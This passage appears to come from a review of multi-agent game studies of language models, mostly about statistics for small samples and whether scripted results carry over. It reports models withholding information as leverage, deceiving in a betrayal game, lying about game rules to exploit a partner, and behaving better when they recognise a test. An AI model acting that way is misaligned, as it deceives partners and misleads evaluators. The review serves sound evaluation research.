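| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
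| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored poorly when they had to ask for and share information themselves, but for different reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash did well once software did the asking, so it had been willing to share but bad at asking. o3 did well only when software did the answering. In its private notes, o3 often described information as a "bargaining chip", and 39 percent of the notes mentioned withholding, leverage or putting its own tasks first, compared with none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

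The diagnosis is less convincing for o3-mini. Automating its requests cut its score from 50 to 17 percent, even though the software did part of its work. o3-mini submitted 95 percent of the tasks for which it had all the information when nothing was automated, but only 61 percent when requests were automated. Failing to submit a finished task isn't a refusal to help others. Only 0.1 percent of its notes mentioned withholding or leverage, and it may instead have been unable to handle so many requests.

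Yadav and colleagues also tried three remedies. The first was a short instruction to request what you need, send what others ask for and submit finished tasks at once. The second was a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece shared. The third was to hide the other agents' earnings, the public system messages and each agent's own earlier notes. The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, as one would expect of a model that had been holding back. The instruction alone doubled GPT-5-mini's output, while the bonus raised it by 75 percent. That model may not have understood that cooperating meant answering every request. Hiding information had mixed effects. GPT-4.1-mini's output more than doubled, though only from about 12 to 25 tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 15 percent.

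The study found almost no relationship between general ability and performance (a correlation of 0.16). But with eight models, only a correlation above about 0.7 would have been statistically significant. Comparisons between models from the same developer were also inconsistent, since the smaller o3-mini did better than o3, but the smaller Gemini Flash did worse than Gemini Pro.

No small open-weight model took part. GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial model, did badly in all three conditions. It rarely submitted even the tasks it could have completed, which could easily have looked like selfishness if only its overall score of 6 percent had been reported.

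### One trained agent in a group

Most of these experiments used groups of identical models, but a small model may behave differently in a mixed group. Curvo and Dragomir found that strong models in GovSim could lead weaker ones to adopt similar behaviour. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, trained a small model to influence other models in this way.

The researchers used a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five agents. In each of ten rounds, each team's members argued in turn about what to do, then decided by majority vote. The researchers had a large model, Kimi-K2, produce examples of agents arguing for cooperation, then trained Qwen3-14B on them.

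Untrained Qwen3-14B teams cooperated in 25 percent of rounds. Replacing one of the five agents with the trained version raised this to 62 percent, and adding more trained agents raised it to as much as 96 percent. The trained agent also raised cooperation when its untrained teammates were Llama 3.1 8B, from about 65 to 92 percent.

Hsing and colleagues attribute the effect to persuasion. When they let the trained agent announce its vote but not argue for it, the cooperation rate was 38 percent. But this test doesn't isolate the effect of the arguments. Three or four trained agents can win any vote without help, yet the rate was only 50 percent when they couldn't argue. Either the restriction changed how the trained agents voted, or the figure also counts an opposing team that kept defecting.

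The training examples recommended cooperation whatever the other team did, and the researchers removed any that recommended retaliation. A team that follows this advice against an opponent that always defects loses 6 points in an ordinary round, compared with 3 if it defects too. The higher cooperation rate is therefore an improvement only if the other team also cooperates.

Among the untrained teams, cooperation did not consistently rise with model size. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated in 62 to 70 percent of rounds, depending on the story, and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small in 36 to 46 percent. Qwen3-14B cooperated least, although it is larger than the Llama model. Training a model on a few thousand well-chosen examples may change its cooperation more than adding a few billion parameters.

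### Comparing sizes within a family

A fairer test of size compares models from the same family. Gunal, Lin and Bouneffouf come closest to this in *Theory of Mind in Prisoner's Dilemma with Small LLMs*, which tests three families of small models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. They told each model to maximise its own points, and in a second version the model also had to predict its opponent's next move. The table shows the percentage of moves that were cooperative.

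| Family | About 3B | 7B or 8B | About 3B, with prediction | 7B or 8B, with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 36 | 58 | 8 | 54 |
| Qwen | 66 | 69 | 49 | 74 |
| Falcon | 90 | 51 | 0 | 57 |

When the prompt didn't ask for a prediction, the larger Llama model cooperated more than the smaller one, the larger Falcon model cooperated less, and the two Qwen models were about equal. When it did, the larger model cooperated more in all three families, so this single change to the prompt reversed the result for Falcon. Qwen also cooperated more than Llama at both sizes, but the Llama models cooperated more in the public-goods game and in Hsing and colleagues' team game.

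Even this comparison varies more than model size. The smaller models played one another as well as fixed strategies, while the larger ones played only fixed strategies. The paired models also come from different releases, such as Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.1. One prompt required a single-word answer and the other a list of two words. Falcon 3B's switch from 90 percent cooperation to none could reflect distrust of its opponent, but a model that gives the same answer every time may also be reacting to the format.

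Parse failures can make model size appear to affect cooperation when it doesn't. Suppose a small and a large model both always defect, but the software can't parse 20 percent of the small model's replies and replaces each with a random choice between cooperating and defecting. The small model then appears to cooperate 10 percent of the time. If both models always cooperate, the small one appears to cooperate only 90 percent of the time. In GovSim's fishing scenario, a misread number could even use up the fish for the whole group.

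The evidence for a size effect is therefore strongest for competence. The small models of 2024 managed a shared resource badly, and they did better when given the right number or trained to reason. There is no comparable evidence that small models are less willing to cooperate. Their cooperation rates range from 0 to 90 percent in Gunal and colleagues' study alone, and the same 3-billion-parameter model produced both extremes.

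## How much can a small number of runs show?

Many of the model comparisons described so far use ten or twenty games per model. Ten games are enough to detect a very large difference, such as 90 percent versus 20 percent, but not to rank models that differ by 10 or 20 percentage points. The evidence is even weaker when the games share a scenario, a counterpart or a trained model.

### The uncertainty in one success rate

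Suppose a model reaches a deal in 7 of 10 games. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a success rate, runs from about 40 to 89 percent. If researchers repeated the ten games many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the model's true rate.

For an observed rate *p* in *n* games, the interval is the centre plus or minus the half-width:

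> centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)
>
> half-width = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95 percent interval, *z* is 1.96, so the centre is the success rate after adding about two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures, which pulls extreme results towards one-half. The half-width depends mostly on the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, so halving the width takes about four times as many games.

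| Result | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 40–89% |
| 14 of 20 | 48–85% |
| 35 of 50 | 56–81% |
| 70 of 100 | 60–78% |
| 700 of 1,000 | 67–73% |

A perfect score is less conclusive than it looks. After 10 successes in 10 games, the interval still reaches down to 72 percent.

A common shortcut leaves out the *z*² terms and uses *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). After 10 successes in 10, this gives an interval of zero width, which would imply that the model never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the shortcut in *Position*, using simulated results where they knew the true rate. With 100 questions, its 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time, and less often with fewer. Wilson intervals performed well, as did simple Bayesian intervals, which are calculated by assuming that every rate is equally likely and then updating on the results.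 For 7 in 10, the Bayesian interval is 39 to 89 percent, almost the same as Wilson's.

Intervals this wide can explain some apparent contradictions. Qwen 2.5 7B reached an acceptable deal in 3 of 10 six-party negotiations in one replication and 13 of 20 in the other. The gap is 35 percentage points, but its 95 percent interval runs from −2 to +61, so chance alone could account for it. The two groups also used different software, which may have contributed.

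### Telling two models apart

Before a test, researchers can calculate how many games they need to detect a given difference. The chance of detecting a difference that really exists is called power, and 80 percent is a common target. For two models with true success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the approximate number of games per model is:

> *n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

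The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent. The term in square brackets is the random variation in the two models' results, and the last term is the square of the difference between their rates. For rates of 60 and 75 percent, this gives 7.84 × 0.4275 / 0.0225, or about 150 games per model. Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many games. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more general version of the formula and calculates that detecting a 3-point gap on a typical question-and-answer test takes about 970 questions.

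If two models' true win rates are 60 and 75 percent, a test with ten games per model would detect the difference about one time in nine. In 31 percent of such tests, the weaker model would win at least as many games as the stronger one. The gap would have to exceed 50 percentage points for a test of this size to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

In the Carrot-Parsnip tournament, Ministral 8B won 45 of 100 games and Claude Haiku 3 won 36. To find the uncertainty in the difference, add the two variances and take the square root:

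> √(0.45 × 0.55/100 + 0.36 × 0.64/100) = 0.069

The interval is 9 ± 1.96 × 6.9 points, or −4.5 to +22.5. It includes zero, so the tournament results aren't enough to tell which model is better. Detecting a true gap of this size reliably would take about 460 games per model.

Even the figure of 100 games overstates the evidence, because each model's total includes ten games against itself. These are counted once for each side, so they always add 10 wins out of 20. Without them, the score is 35 to 26, each out of 80, and the interval still includes zero.

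*The Traitors* ran only ten games per model, but its largest differences hold up. GPT-4o's traitors survived 60 percentage points more often than GPT-4o-mini's, with an interval of roughly 33 to 87 points. Smaller differences are less certain. A lone faithful player spotted a traitor before the others did 16 percent of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 11 percent with DeepSeek-V3, but the interval for that difference runs from about −10 to +20 points, which includes zero. The paper describes its runs as a proof of concept and says there are too few for definitive significance tests.

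### Why games and rounds are not independent

These formulas assume that the results are independent, meaning that once you know the model's true rate, one result doesn't help you predict the next. This assumption is often false in multi-agent games.

In the ten games of *The Traitors* with GPT-4o-mini, a third of the 30 traitors survived. Results for traitors in the same game are not independent, because the faithful players win only by removing all three. Counting each game as one result, and using the spread between games that the paper reports, gives an interval of about 7 to 60 percent for the survival rate. Treating the 30 traitors as independent results would give a narrower interval of 19 to 51 percent.

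Rounds within a game are not independent either. A grim-trigger counterpart never cooperates again after one defection, so an early defection changes every later round. Results from different games can also be correlated because the games share an easy scenario.

Statisticians call a group of linked results a cluster and measure the loss of information with the design effect:

> design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

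Here *m* is the number of results per cluster, and ρ measures how similar results within a cluster are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The effective sample size is the number of results divided by the design effect. If ten trust games have five rounds each and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 50 rounds provide about as much information as 17 independent ones.

Tabacof and Joglekar used only 64 sets of preferences for each seller's 1,152 negotiations, so each set appeared in 18 of them. The effective sample size depends on how similar those 18 results are:

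| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,152 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 427 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 121 |
| 1 | 18.0 | 64 |

The researchers treated the 64 sets as their sample, which avoids having to assume a value for ρ.

Ignoring clusters can make results look much more precise than they are. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school maths problems, many of which were variants of the same template. The score typically varied by 2.7 points between samples of 100 problems from 100 templates, but by 9.2 points when each sample had ten variants of each of ten templates. For the ten-template samples, ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the right score only 51 percent of the time. Ten versions of one bargaining scenario could cause the same problem, although the study didn't test games.

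Clustering is most extreme at low temperatures, where ten games may amount to one game repeated ten times. Ten successes then count as one, and the lower end of the confidence interval drops from 72 to 21 percent. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

### More games do not replace more scenarios

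Suppose a model's success rate averages 60 percent across scenarios, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The table shows the standard error (the typical error in the estimated average) for different ways of spreading the games across scenarios.

| Scenarios | Games per scenario | Total games | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 20 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 8 points |
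| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 6 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5 points |

One hundred games in 100 scenarios give a better estimate of the average success rate than 10,000 games in ten scenarios. Repeating a scenario measures its success rate precisely but doesn't show whether that scenario is unusually easy.

Repeating games against one counterpart can't show whether a result holds against others. Tabacof and Joglekar's smallest seller model, trained at ten times the standard rate, improved against one test buyer but not the other. More games against the first buyer would have made the misleading result look more certain.

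Results also vary between training runs, and testing a single trained copy in 10,000 games can't reveal that variation. When Piche and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B to reciprocate, two of eight runs ended in greedy play. At that rate, someone who trained the model only once would have a one-in-four chance of seeing a failure and might reject the method.

### Many measures and missing games

If no real differences exist, each test at the usual 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent.

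*The Traitors* reports ten measures for three models. Two equal 1.00 for every model, two others have identical values, and another two always add up to 1. That leaves six distinct measures and 18 pairwise comparisons between models. If these comparisons were independent and each had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 60 percent.

The Holm correction reduces this risk. Researchers sort their *p*-values from smallest to largest. A *p*-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme if there were no real difference. With four tests, the smallest *p*-value must be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Tabacof and Joglekar applied this correction to the gains of their four sellers at the standard training rate. The gains of the three larger models passed easily, while the smallest model's gain had a *p*-value of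 0.91.

The correction works only if researchers count every comparison they might have reported. If they look at deal rates, prices, message length and tone, then report whichever differs most, they have in effect run many tests. Tabacof and Joglekar fixed four checks for unwanted behaviour in advance and added others after seeing results. One added check counted how often a seller's turns began with the same three words. They recorded one 31-billion-parameter seller's high value as a failure, although they had earlier treated comparable values in a 12-billion-parameter seller as a normal effect of the training. They disclose this and label the check as added later, so readers can give it less weight.

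Unreadable replies cause an error that doesn't shrink with more games. In the earlier example, a model cooperates in 60 percent of its readable replies, and 20 percent of all replies are unreadable. With 1,000 independent replies, dropping the unreadable ones gives an interval of 57 to 63 percent, but the rate over all replies could be anywhere from 48 to 68 percent. Researchers should report that range along with the interval. Games that fail for technical reasons unrelated to the model, such as a lost connection, can be run again.

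### The So Long Sucker project

So Long Sucker is a four-player game that John Nash and three colleagues designed in 1950. Players place coloured chips on piles and capture a pile by matching the chip below. A player who runs out of chips needs help from another player to stay in the game. Only one player can win, so every alliance eventually has to end.

In January 2026, a project had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B play 146 games against one another. None of these models is small. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* reports that Gemini's win rate rose from 9 percent in simple games to 90 percent in complex ones, while GPT-OSS's fell from 67 to 10 percent. Apart Research's *Deception Scales* concludes that the ability to deceive grows with task complexity.

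The published percentages imply the following numbers of games and wins:

| Chips per player | Messages | Games | Gemini wins | GPT-OSS wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 43 | 4 (9%) | 29 (67%) |
| 3 | Yes | 43 | 15 (35%) | 14 (33%) |
| 5 | No | 20 | 8 (40%) | 8 (40%) |
| 5 | Yes | 20 | 10 (50%) | 7 (35%) |
| 7 | No | 10 | 7 (70%) | 2 (20%) |
| 7 | Yes | 10 | 9 (90%) | 1 (10%) |

The 90 percent figure comes from ten games, with an interval of 60 to 98 percent. The headline comparison also changes both game length and messaging, since it sets 9 percent in short games without messages against 90 percent in long games with them. A follow-up with the same title, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, instead gives 9, 40 and 70 percent, which match the results from games without messages.

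Gemini's rise holds up in a fair comparison. Between the shortest and longest games, its win rate rose by 55 percentage points with messages (interval 21 to 70) and by 61 without them (28 to 81). GPT-OSS's fall is clear only without messages. The two changes aren't separate findings, because each game has one winner and Gemini's wins leave fewer for the others.

The games don't show that deception caused the rise. Gemini gained about as much from longer games when the players couldn't exchange messages, so it didn't need persuasive lies to improve. Luck also matters less in a longer game, which would help a stronger player even if nobody lied. In the longest games, Gemini won nine with messages and seven without, and the interval for the difference in win rate runs from −16 to +51 percentage points.

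The counts of deceptive behaviour are weaker evidence. The project reports 237 "gaslighting phrases" from Gemini, the combined total for "look at the board", "obviously", "as promised" and "you're hallucinating". The January article presents these as Gemini's signature phrases, so the list probably came from Gemini's own messages. If so, Gemini was bound to score highest. Apart Research also lists 107 cases in which private notes contradicted public statements and attributes nine of them to GPT-OSS, but says GPT-OSS never wrote a private note.

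In the follow-up, people played 605 games against teams of three models and won 88 percent of them. They won only 60 percent against the hardest mixed team, which is why the follow-up calls mixed teams the real challenge. But they played that team only five times and won three, so the interval for their win rate is 23 to 88 percent. This is weak evidence that the team was unusually hard to beat.

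### How to learn more from the same number of games

Pairing is often the easiest way to learn more from a small number of runs. Both models play the same scenarios with the same private values and counterparts, and the researchers analyse the difference between the two models' results in each scenario. Much of the variation caused by easy and hard scenarios then cancels out.

Tabacof and Joglekar's 4.5-billion-parameter seller scored 0.429 before training and 0.453 after training at the standard rate, each with an interval of about ±0.023. If the two sets of games are treated as unrelated, the gain is between −0.01 and +0.06, so training might have had no effect. Pairing the scores by scenario narrows the interval to between +0.011 and +0.035. Without pairing, they would have needed about seven times as many scenarios to get the same precision.

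For clustered results, researchers can use a **clustered bootstrap**. A program draws whole clusters at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many as in the original data, then recalculates the average difference. It repeats both steps thousands of times and takes the range of the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. Tabacof and Joglekar resampled their 64 sets 10,000 times.

A clustered bootstrap needs a fair number of clusters. In Qiu's tests with ten templates, the bootstrap's 95 percent intervals contained the right score 85 percent of the time. On a set of programming tasks, they contained it 53 percent of the time when the tasks came from two software projects and never when the tasks came from one. Qiu got much better results by estimating ρ from earlier data and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect.

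Bayesian methods are another option when there are few clusters. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small clustered tests, only a Bayesian model that let success rates vary between clusters gave intervals of the right width. Miller's formula for clustered errors, which assumes a large sample, gave intervals that were too narrow.

A Bayesian analysis can also estimate the probability that one model is better than another. For the 45 and 36 wins in Carrot-Parsnip, it gives Ministral 8B about a 90 percent chance of having the higher true win rate. This is some evidence in its favour, even though the interval for the difference includes zero. But the calculation assumes that the games are independent, and the result applies only to these opponents.

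**Preregistration**, which Taylor and Bergen used in their study of lying, reduces the temptation to choose a flattering measure or stop when the results look good. The preregistered plan should cover the main comparison, the number of games, the treatment of unreadable replies and the analysis. Researchers can still explore the data afterwards if they say so. Tabacof and Joglekar fixed their protocol before testing any seller and published a list of departures from it, including extra games they had planned but didn't run. They also warn that if the interval for a small group of games includes zero, that doesn't show that training had no effect in that group.

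### What a ten-run pilot is good for

A pilot of ten games is good for finding common faults in the test. If a problem affects 20 percent of games, ten games have an 89 percent chance of showing it at least once. For a problem that affects 2 percent of games, the chance is only 18 percent. Tabacof and Joglekar required each seller to pass a short pilot with no unreadable turns. The seller trained at ten times the standard rate produced 3 unreadable turns out of 54. They recorded the exception and tested it anyway, because they wanted to measure how well it kept to the format.

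A pilot can also show that a behaviour is possible. One game in which a small model invents a rival offer shows that it can do so, although ten games give only a rough idea of how often it does.

Researchers can also use a pilot to estimate how much time, computation and money a proper test would take. One game of *The Traitors* takes about ten minutes and 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). At that rate, 150 games per model would take 75 million tokens and, if run one after another, 25 hours. A game of Carrot-Parsnip with GPT-4o mini costs two or three cents, so 150 games would cost less than $5.

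In a ten-game pilot, playing two games in each of five scenarios is usually more useful than playing all ten in one, because it gives a first indication of how much results vary between scenarios. If the researchers change the prompt or scoring after looking at the pilot, they should leave those ten games out of the final results.

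## Do results from scripted scenarios carry over to other settings?

A model that cooperates in 80 percent of 1,000 identical games may behave differently with a reworded prompt, a new partner or real goods to trade. Researchers have tested several such changes, mostly on large and commercial models.

### The case for scripting

A script lets the experimenter change one thing at a time. Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange in their office game, so they could better tell which agents withheld information and which never asked for it.

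Other researchers can also repeat a scripted test exactly, and it can have a known right answer, such as the best possible play against Zhang and colleagues' programmed counterpart. In a real sale, an observer rarely learns the lowest price the seller would have accepted, so it is hard to judge how well the buyer did.

Yadav and colleagues also give a reason to expect their results to carry over. Agents that fail to cooperate when they lose nothing by helping would probably do worse when they would lose something, so the researchers think they have probably underestimated the problem. This reasoning applies only to failures, since a model that shares information when it loses nothing may withhold it when sharing would put it at a disadvantage. Even a failure may not carry over if it was caused by unfamiliar commands or formats, which often trip up small models.

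### How much the wording matters

Sometimes the prompt tells models to cooperate in a test that is supposed to measure whether they cooperate. Jiang and Akçakır ran role-play negotiations in which each side had an alternative if the talks failed. Removing explicit instructions to cooperate lowered the success rate by 50 to 80 percent. The rate without those instructions was also 50 to 60 percent lower than the human results in earlier studies. If these are relative drops, a model that succeeded in 90 percent of games with the instructions would succeed in 18 to 45 percent without them.

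Jiang and Akçakır have published only a short abstract, which doesn't name the models, give the number of games or define success. If success means reaching any agreement, the instructions may have made the models less selective about deals without making them better negotiators.

One study found that giving the agents agreeable personalities had only a marginal effect. In *SOTOPIA-S4* (2025), which presents a tool for running social simulations, personality had a very large effect. Simulated job candidates with agreeable personalities reached a deal with an AI hiring manager in 95 percent of talks, and disagreeable ones never did. The total number of points was fixed, so the agreeable candidates' deal rate isn't evidence that they found trades that helped both sides.

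A single number in the prompt can also change the result. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave nine models a score for how similar their partner was to them. In most models, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose from none at 0 percent similarity to full cooperation at 100 percent. This can be sensible, because a near-copy will probably make the same choice. But it means self-play results may depend on whether the prompt identifies the partner as a copy. The effect was much harder to produce in a game with more than two players.

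The October 2026 audit by Ye and colleagues compared several kinds of rewording. Two copies of a model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. The researchers varied three parts of the prompt:

- the layout of the model's character description (a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table)
- the description of the game (in standard terms, in moral terms or in terms of risk)
- the record of earlier rounds (a table or sentences, with or without summary statistics).

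The table shows the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the character | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Record of earlier rounds | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98 percent of rounds with the paragraph, 23 percent with the list and 97 percent with the table. The 95 percent interval for the drop from paragraph to list is 62 to 88 points, so chance can't explain it. The effect of format varied by model. The list and the table each cut Gemini's cooperation by about 36 points, while the list hardly changed DeepSeek's.

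The paragraph and the list described the same character in slightly different words as well as different layouts, and the wording may account for some of the change. The risk version called cooperating the safer move, although a cooperator can end a round with nothing and a defector always gets at least 1 point. Even so, it changed cooperation by less than 8 points compared with the standard description.

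The record of earlier rounds made a statistically significant difference only for GPT-5.2, so some choices may matter little. None of these models is both small and open-weight. Claude Haiku 4.5, from the small commercial tier, had the largest change.

The audit also included a simulated social network in which 100 agents posted about AI regulation for 15 rounds. The researchers measured how much agents interacted with others who shared their opinion, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means they interacted only with such agents. Raising each agent's chance of being active in a round from 30 to 50 percent increased this score by 0.07 to 0.11, depending on the model. Rewriting the character descriptions from lists into prose lowered it by 0.19 for GPT-5.2 but hardly changed it for Claude Haiku 4.5.

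With the prose version, GPT-5.2's agents chose the same type of action, such as a reply or a repost, 99.7 percent of the time, but they chose the same person to respond to only 55 percent of the time. Comparing only the types of action would have missed this change.

### When the partner can react

A program that plays tit-for-tat can't come to trust anyone, so a test against it shows only the tested model's side of the relationship. The program also can't learn to exploit the model's weaknesses.

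To measure how much this matters, Ye and colleagues repeated their layout comparison against four fixed programs: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and random. The table shows how many percentage points the model's cooperation changed when they replaced the paragraph with another layout. For the programs, it gives the average size of the change.

| Model | List, against programs | List, against a copy | Table, against programs | Table, against a copy |
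|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27 | 75 | 59 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 | 78 | 43 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 36 | 7 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 8 |

For GPT-5.2, a test against the fixed programs would have understated the effect of the list and greatly overstated the effect of the table. This may be because two copies of a model can keep each other cooperating, while the same model exploits a program that never retaliates. The results against fixed programs did not reliably predict how a model would play with a partner that reacts.

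Self-play can be just as misleading. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) tested four open-weight models in a 50-round prisoner's dilemma. When the prompt asked only for a move, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 2.5 72B cooperated with their own copies in every round. Llama 3 8B, the only small model, defected in almost every round. When the researchers paired it with any of the larger models, the larger model's cooperation collapsed.

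Someone who had tested the larger models only in self-play would have expected them to keep cooperating. Testing them against a program that always defects would have been useful, since it can show whether a model stops cooperating after its partner cheats.

Partners may also change from round to round. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tested five small open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, over 100 rounds. In one condition, the prompt told the model that it would face a different partner each round. Several models cooperated more than 80 percent of the time, compared with 28.5 percent for people in comparable experiments.

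These models might therefore cooperate with a stranger about as readily as with a long-term partner. If so, a high score against a fixed partner would not be evidence of trust. However, the other player in this condition was an agent without memory, so the test didn't include a group of strangers who could learn from their own experiences.

A scripted opponent can cheat only in ways the experimenter has thought of. When Piche and colleagues trained a small model against GPT-OSS-120B, the small model learned to claim that scissors beat rock, a trick few experimenters would have scripted. Testing whether a model is easy to exploit therefore requires at least one opponent that learns.

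### Familiar games and recognisable tests

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks and articles, so a model may repeat an answer from its training data instead of working out what to do. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested this by changing the prompt step by step. The larger models kept cooperating when the researchers removed the game's name or rescaled its payoffs. They stopped cooperating in every round when neutral labels replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect". Their behaviour seems to have depended more on those two words than on recognising the game.

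Llama 3 8B's good play in the familiar game was poor evidence that it could analyse a new one. It defected almost constantly, and defection is the only equilibrium in the single-round game. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. When the researchers generated 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels, Llama 3 8B's play came close to an equilibrium in only 8 percent of them. The figure was 42 percent for Qwen 2.5 72B, 17 percent for Qwen 2.5 32B and zero for Llama 3 70B.

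They also examined Llama 3 8B's internal calculations using the logit lens, a technique that estimates which answer a language model favours after each of its processing layers. For the first 24 of the 32 layers, defecting was the more likely answer. Near the end, the estimated probability of cooperating rose to 95 percent, and the final layer brought it back down to 39 percent. The researchers could shift the choice anywhere from certain defection to near-certain cooperation by adjusting a single pattern in these calculations.

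So a model that defects in almost every game may be closer to cooperating than its moves suggest. But the internal measurements used a somewhat different prompt format from the games and cover only one small model in detail.

Neutral labels and new payoffs make it harder for a model to rely on memorized material, but they can also make the game harder to understand. If a small model's cooperation changes in the new version, the experimenter has to check whether the model can still correctly state what each move does.

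A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave better than it otherwise would. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* cites several papers from 2024 and 2025 on this problem and describes it as especially serious when a simulation looks very different from a model's normal work. A trust game with coins and numbered rounds fits that description. The cited papers do not cover small models in bargaining or trust games, so it is unclear whether a model with 7 billion parameters would recognise such a game as a test, or play differently if it did.

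### New partners and new situations

The Concordia contest tested a small model on situations that the agents' designers had not seen. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, held at a machine-learning conference in 2024. Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all built on Gemma 2 9B. The teams wrote code around the model that could store memories, do calculations or enforce rules, but they could not change the model itself.

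The scenarios were stories about haggling merchants, friends choosing a pub, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating an alliance and contestants on a reality show. Teams developed their agents on public versions, and the organisers then tested them on 14 hidden versions with different times, places, numbers of players and partners. In some games, most of the players were copies of the tested agent, which showed whether they could keep cooperating with a few outsiders present. In others, the agent had to fit into a group that already had its own way of playing.

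The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from the lowest to the highest score theoretically possible in each scenario. The average approached 0.9 in one scenario but was below 0.5 in most. Only five agents did clearly better than the "rational agent" baseline. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

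Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios. The organisers suggest that the teams may have overfitted their agents, tuning them too closely to the examples they could see. If so, the low scores partly reflect the teams' code and don't show the limit of what the model could do. Gemma 2 also sometimes produced text unrelated to the game, and the contest used no other model for comparison.

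The contest is still the most direct evidence here that a small model can cooperate less well in new scenarios than its success in known ones suggests. Gemma 2 dates from 2024, so newer small models may do better.

### Why simple games may give false reassurance

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which also sponsored the contest, argues that cooperation in simple games is weak evidence about real behaviour. Besides wording, familiarity and test recognition, it points out that current models often don't pursue their goals consistently. A model may cooperate because it hasn't noticed that it could gain by cheating, and the cooperation could disappear in a successor that is better at strategy.

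Cooperation is especially hard to judge in small models, since random moves in a prisoner's dilemma can look like cooperation. Making the game more realistic also makes it more complex, which makes it even harder to separate a model's willingness to cooperate from its general reasoning ability.

The essay recommends studying properties of agents, such as whether they keep commitments even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, how well they judge others and how easily others can exploit them. Researchers would first test how each property affects the outcome when agents interact, then measure how much of it a given model has. They could use several tasks for each property, so that no single story or prompt decides the result. They would use full simulations to check predictions, for example that a group of agents with a certain property will share a resource sustainably.

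This division of work is sensible, but it still requires good scenarios. To test whether a model keeps commitments, researchers need a situation in which the model would gain by breaking one, and the wording of that situation could affect the result. Two measures of the same property may also give different results, as measures of stated and behavioural trust did in Buyl and colleagues' study. The Foundation acknowledges in its essay that a poorly defined or missing property could undermine the approach.

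### A market with real goods

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then wrote listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system for a week without asking the employees for approval.

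Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50 percent chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only the deals from one all-Opus market were real, and participants didn't know which market it was until they had answered a survey. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

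The table compares Opus with Haiku.

| Measure | Difference with Opus | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Selling price, 44 items sold once by each model | +$3.64 | 0.011 |
| Selling price, all four markets | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Buying price, all four markets | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
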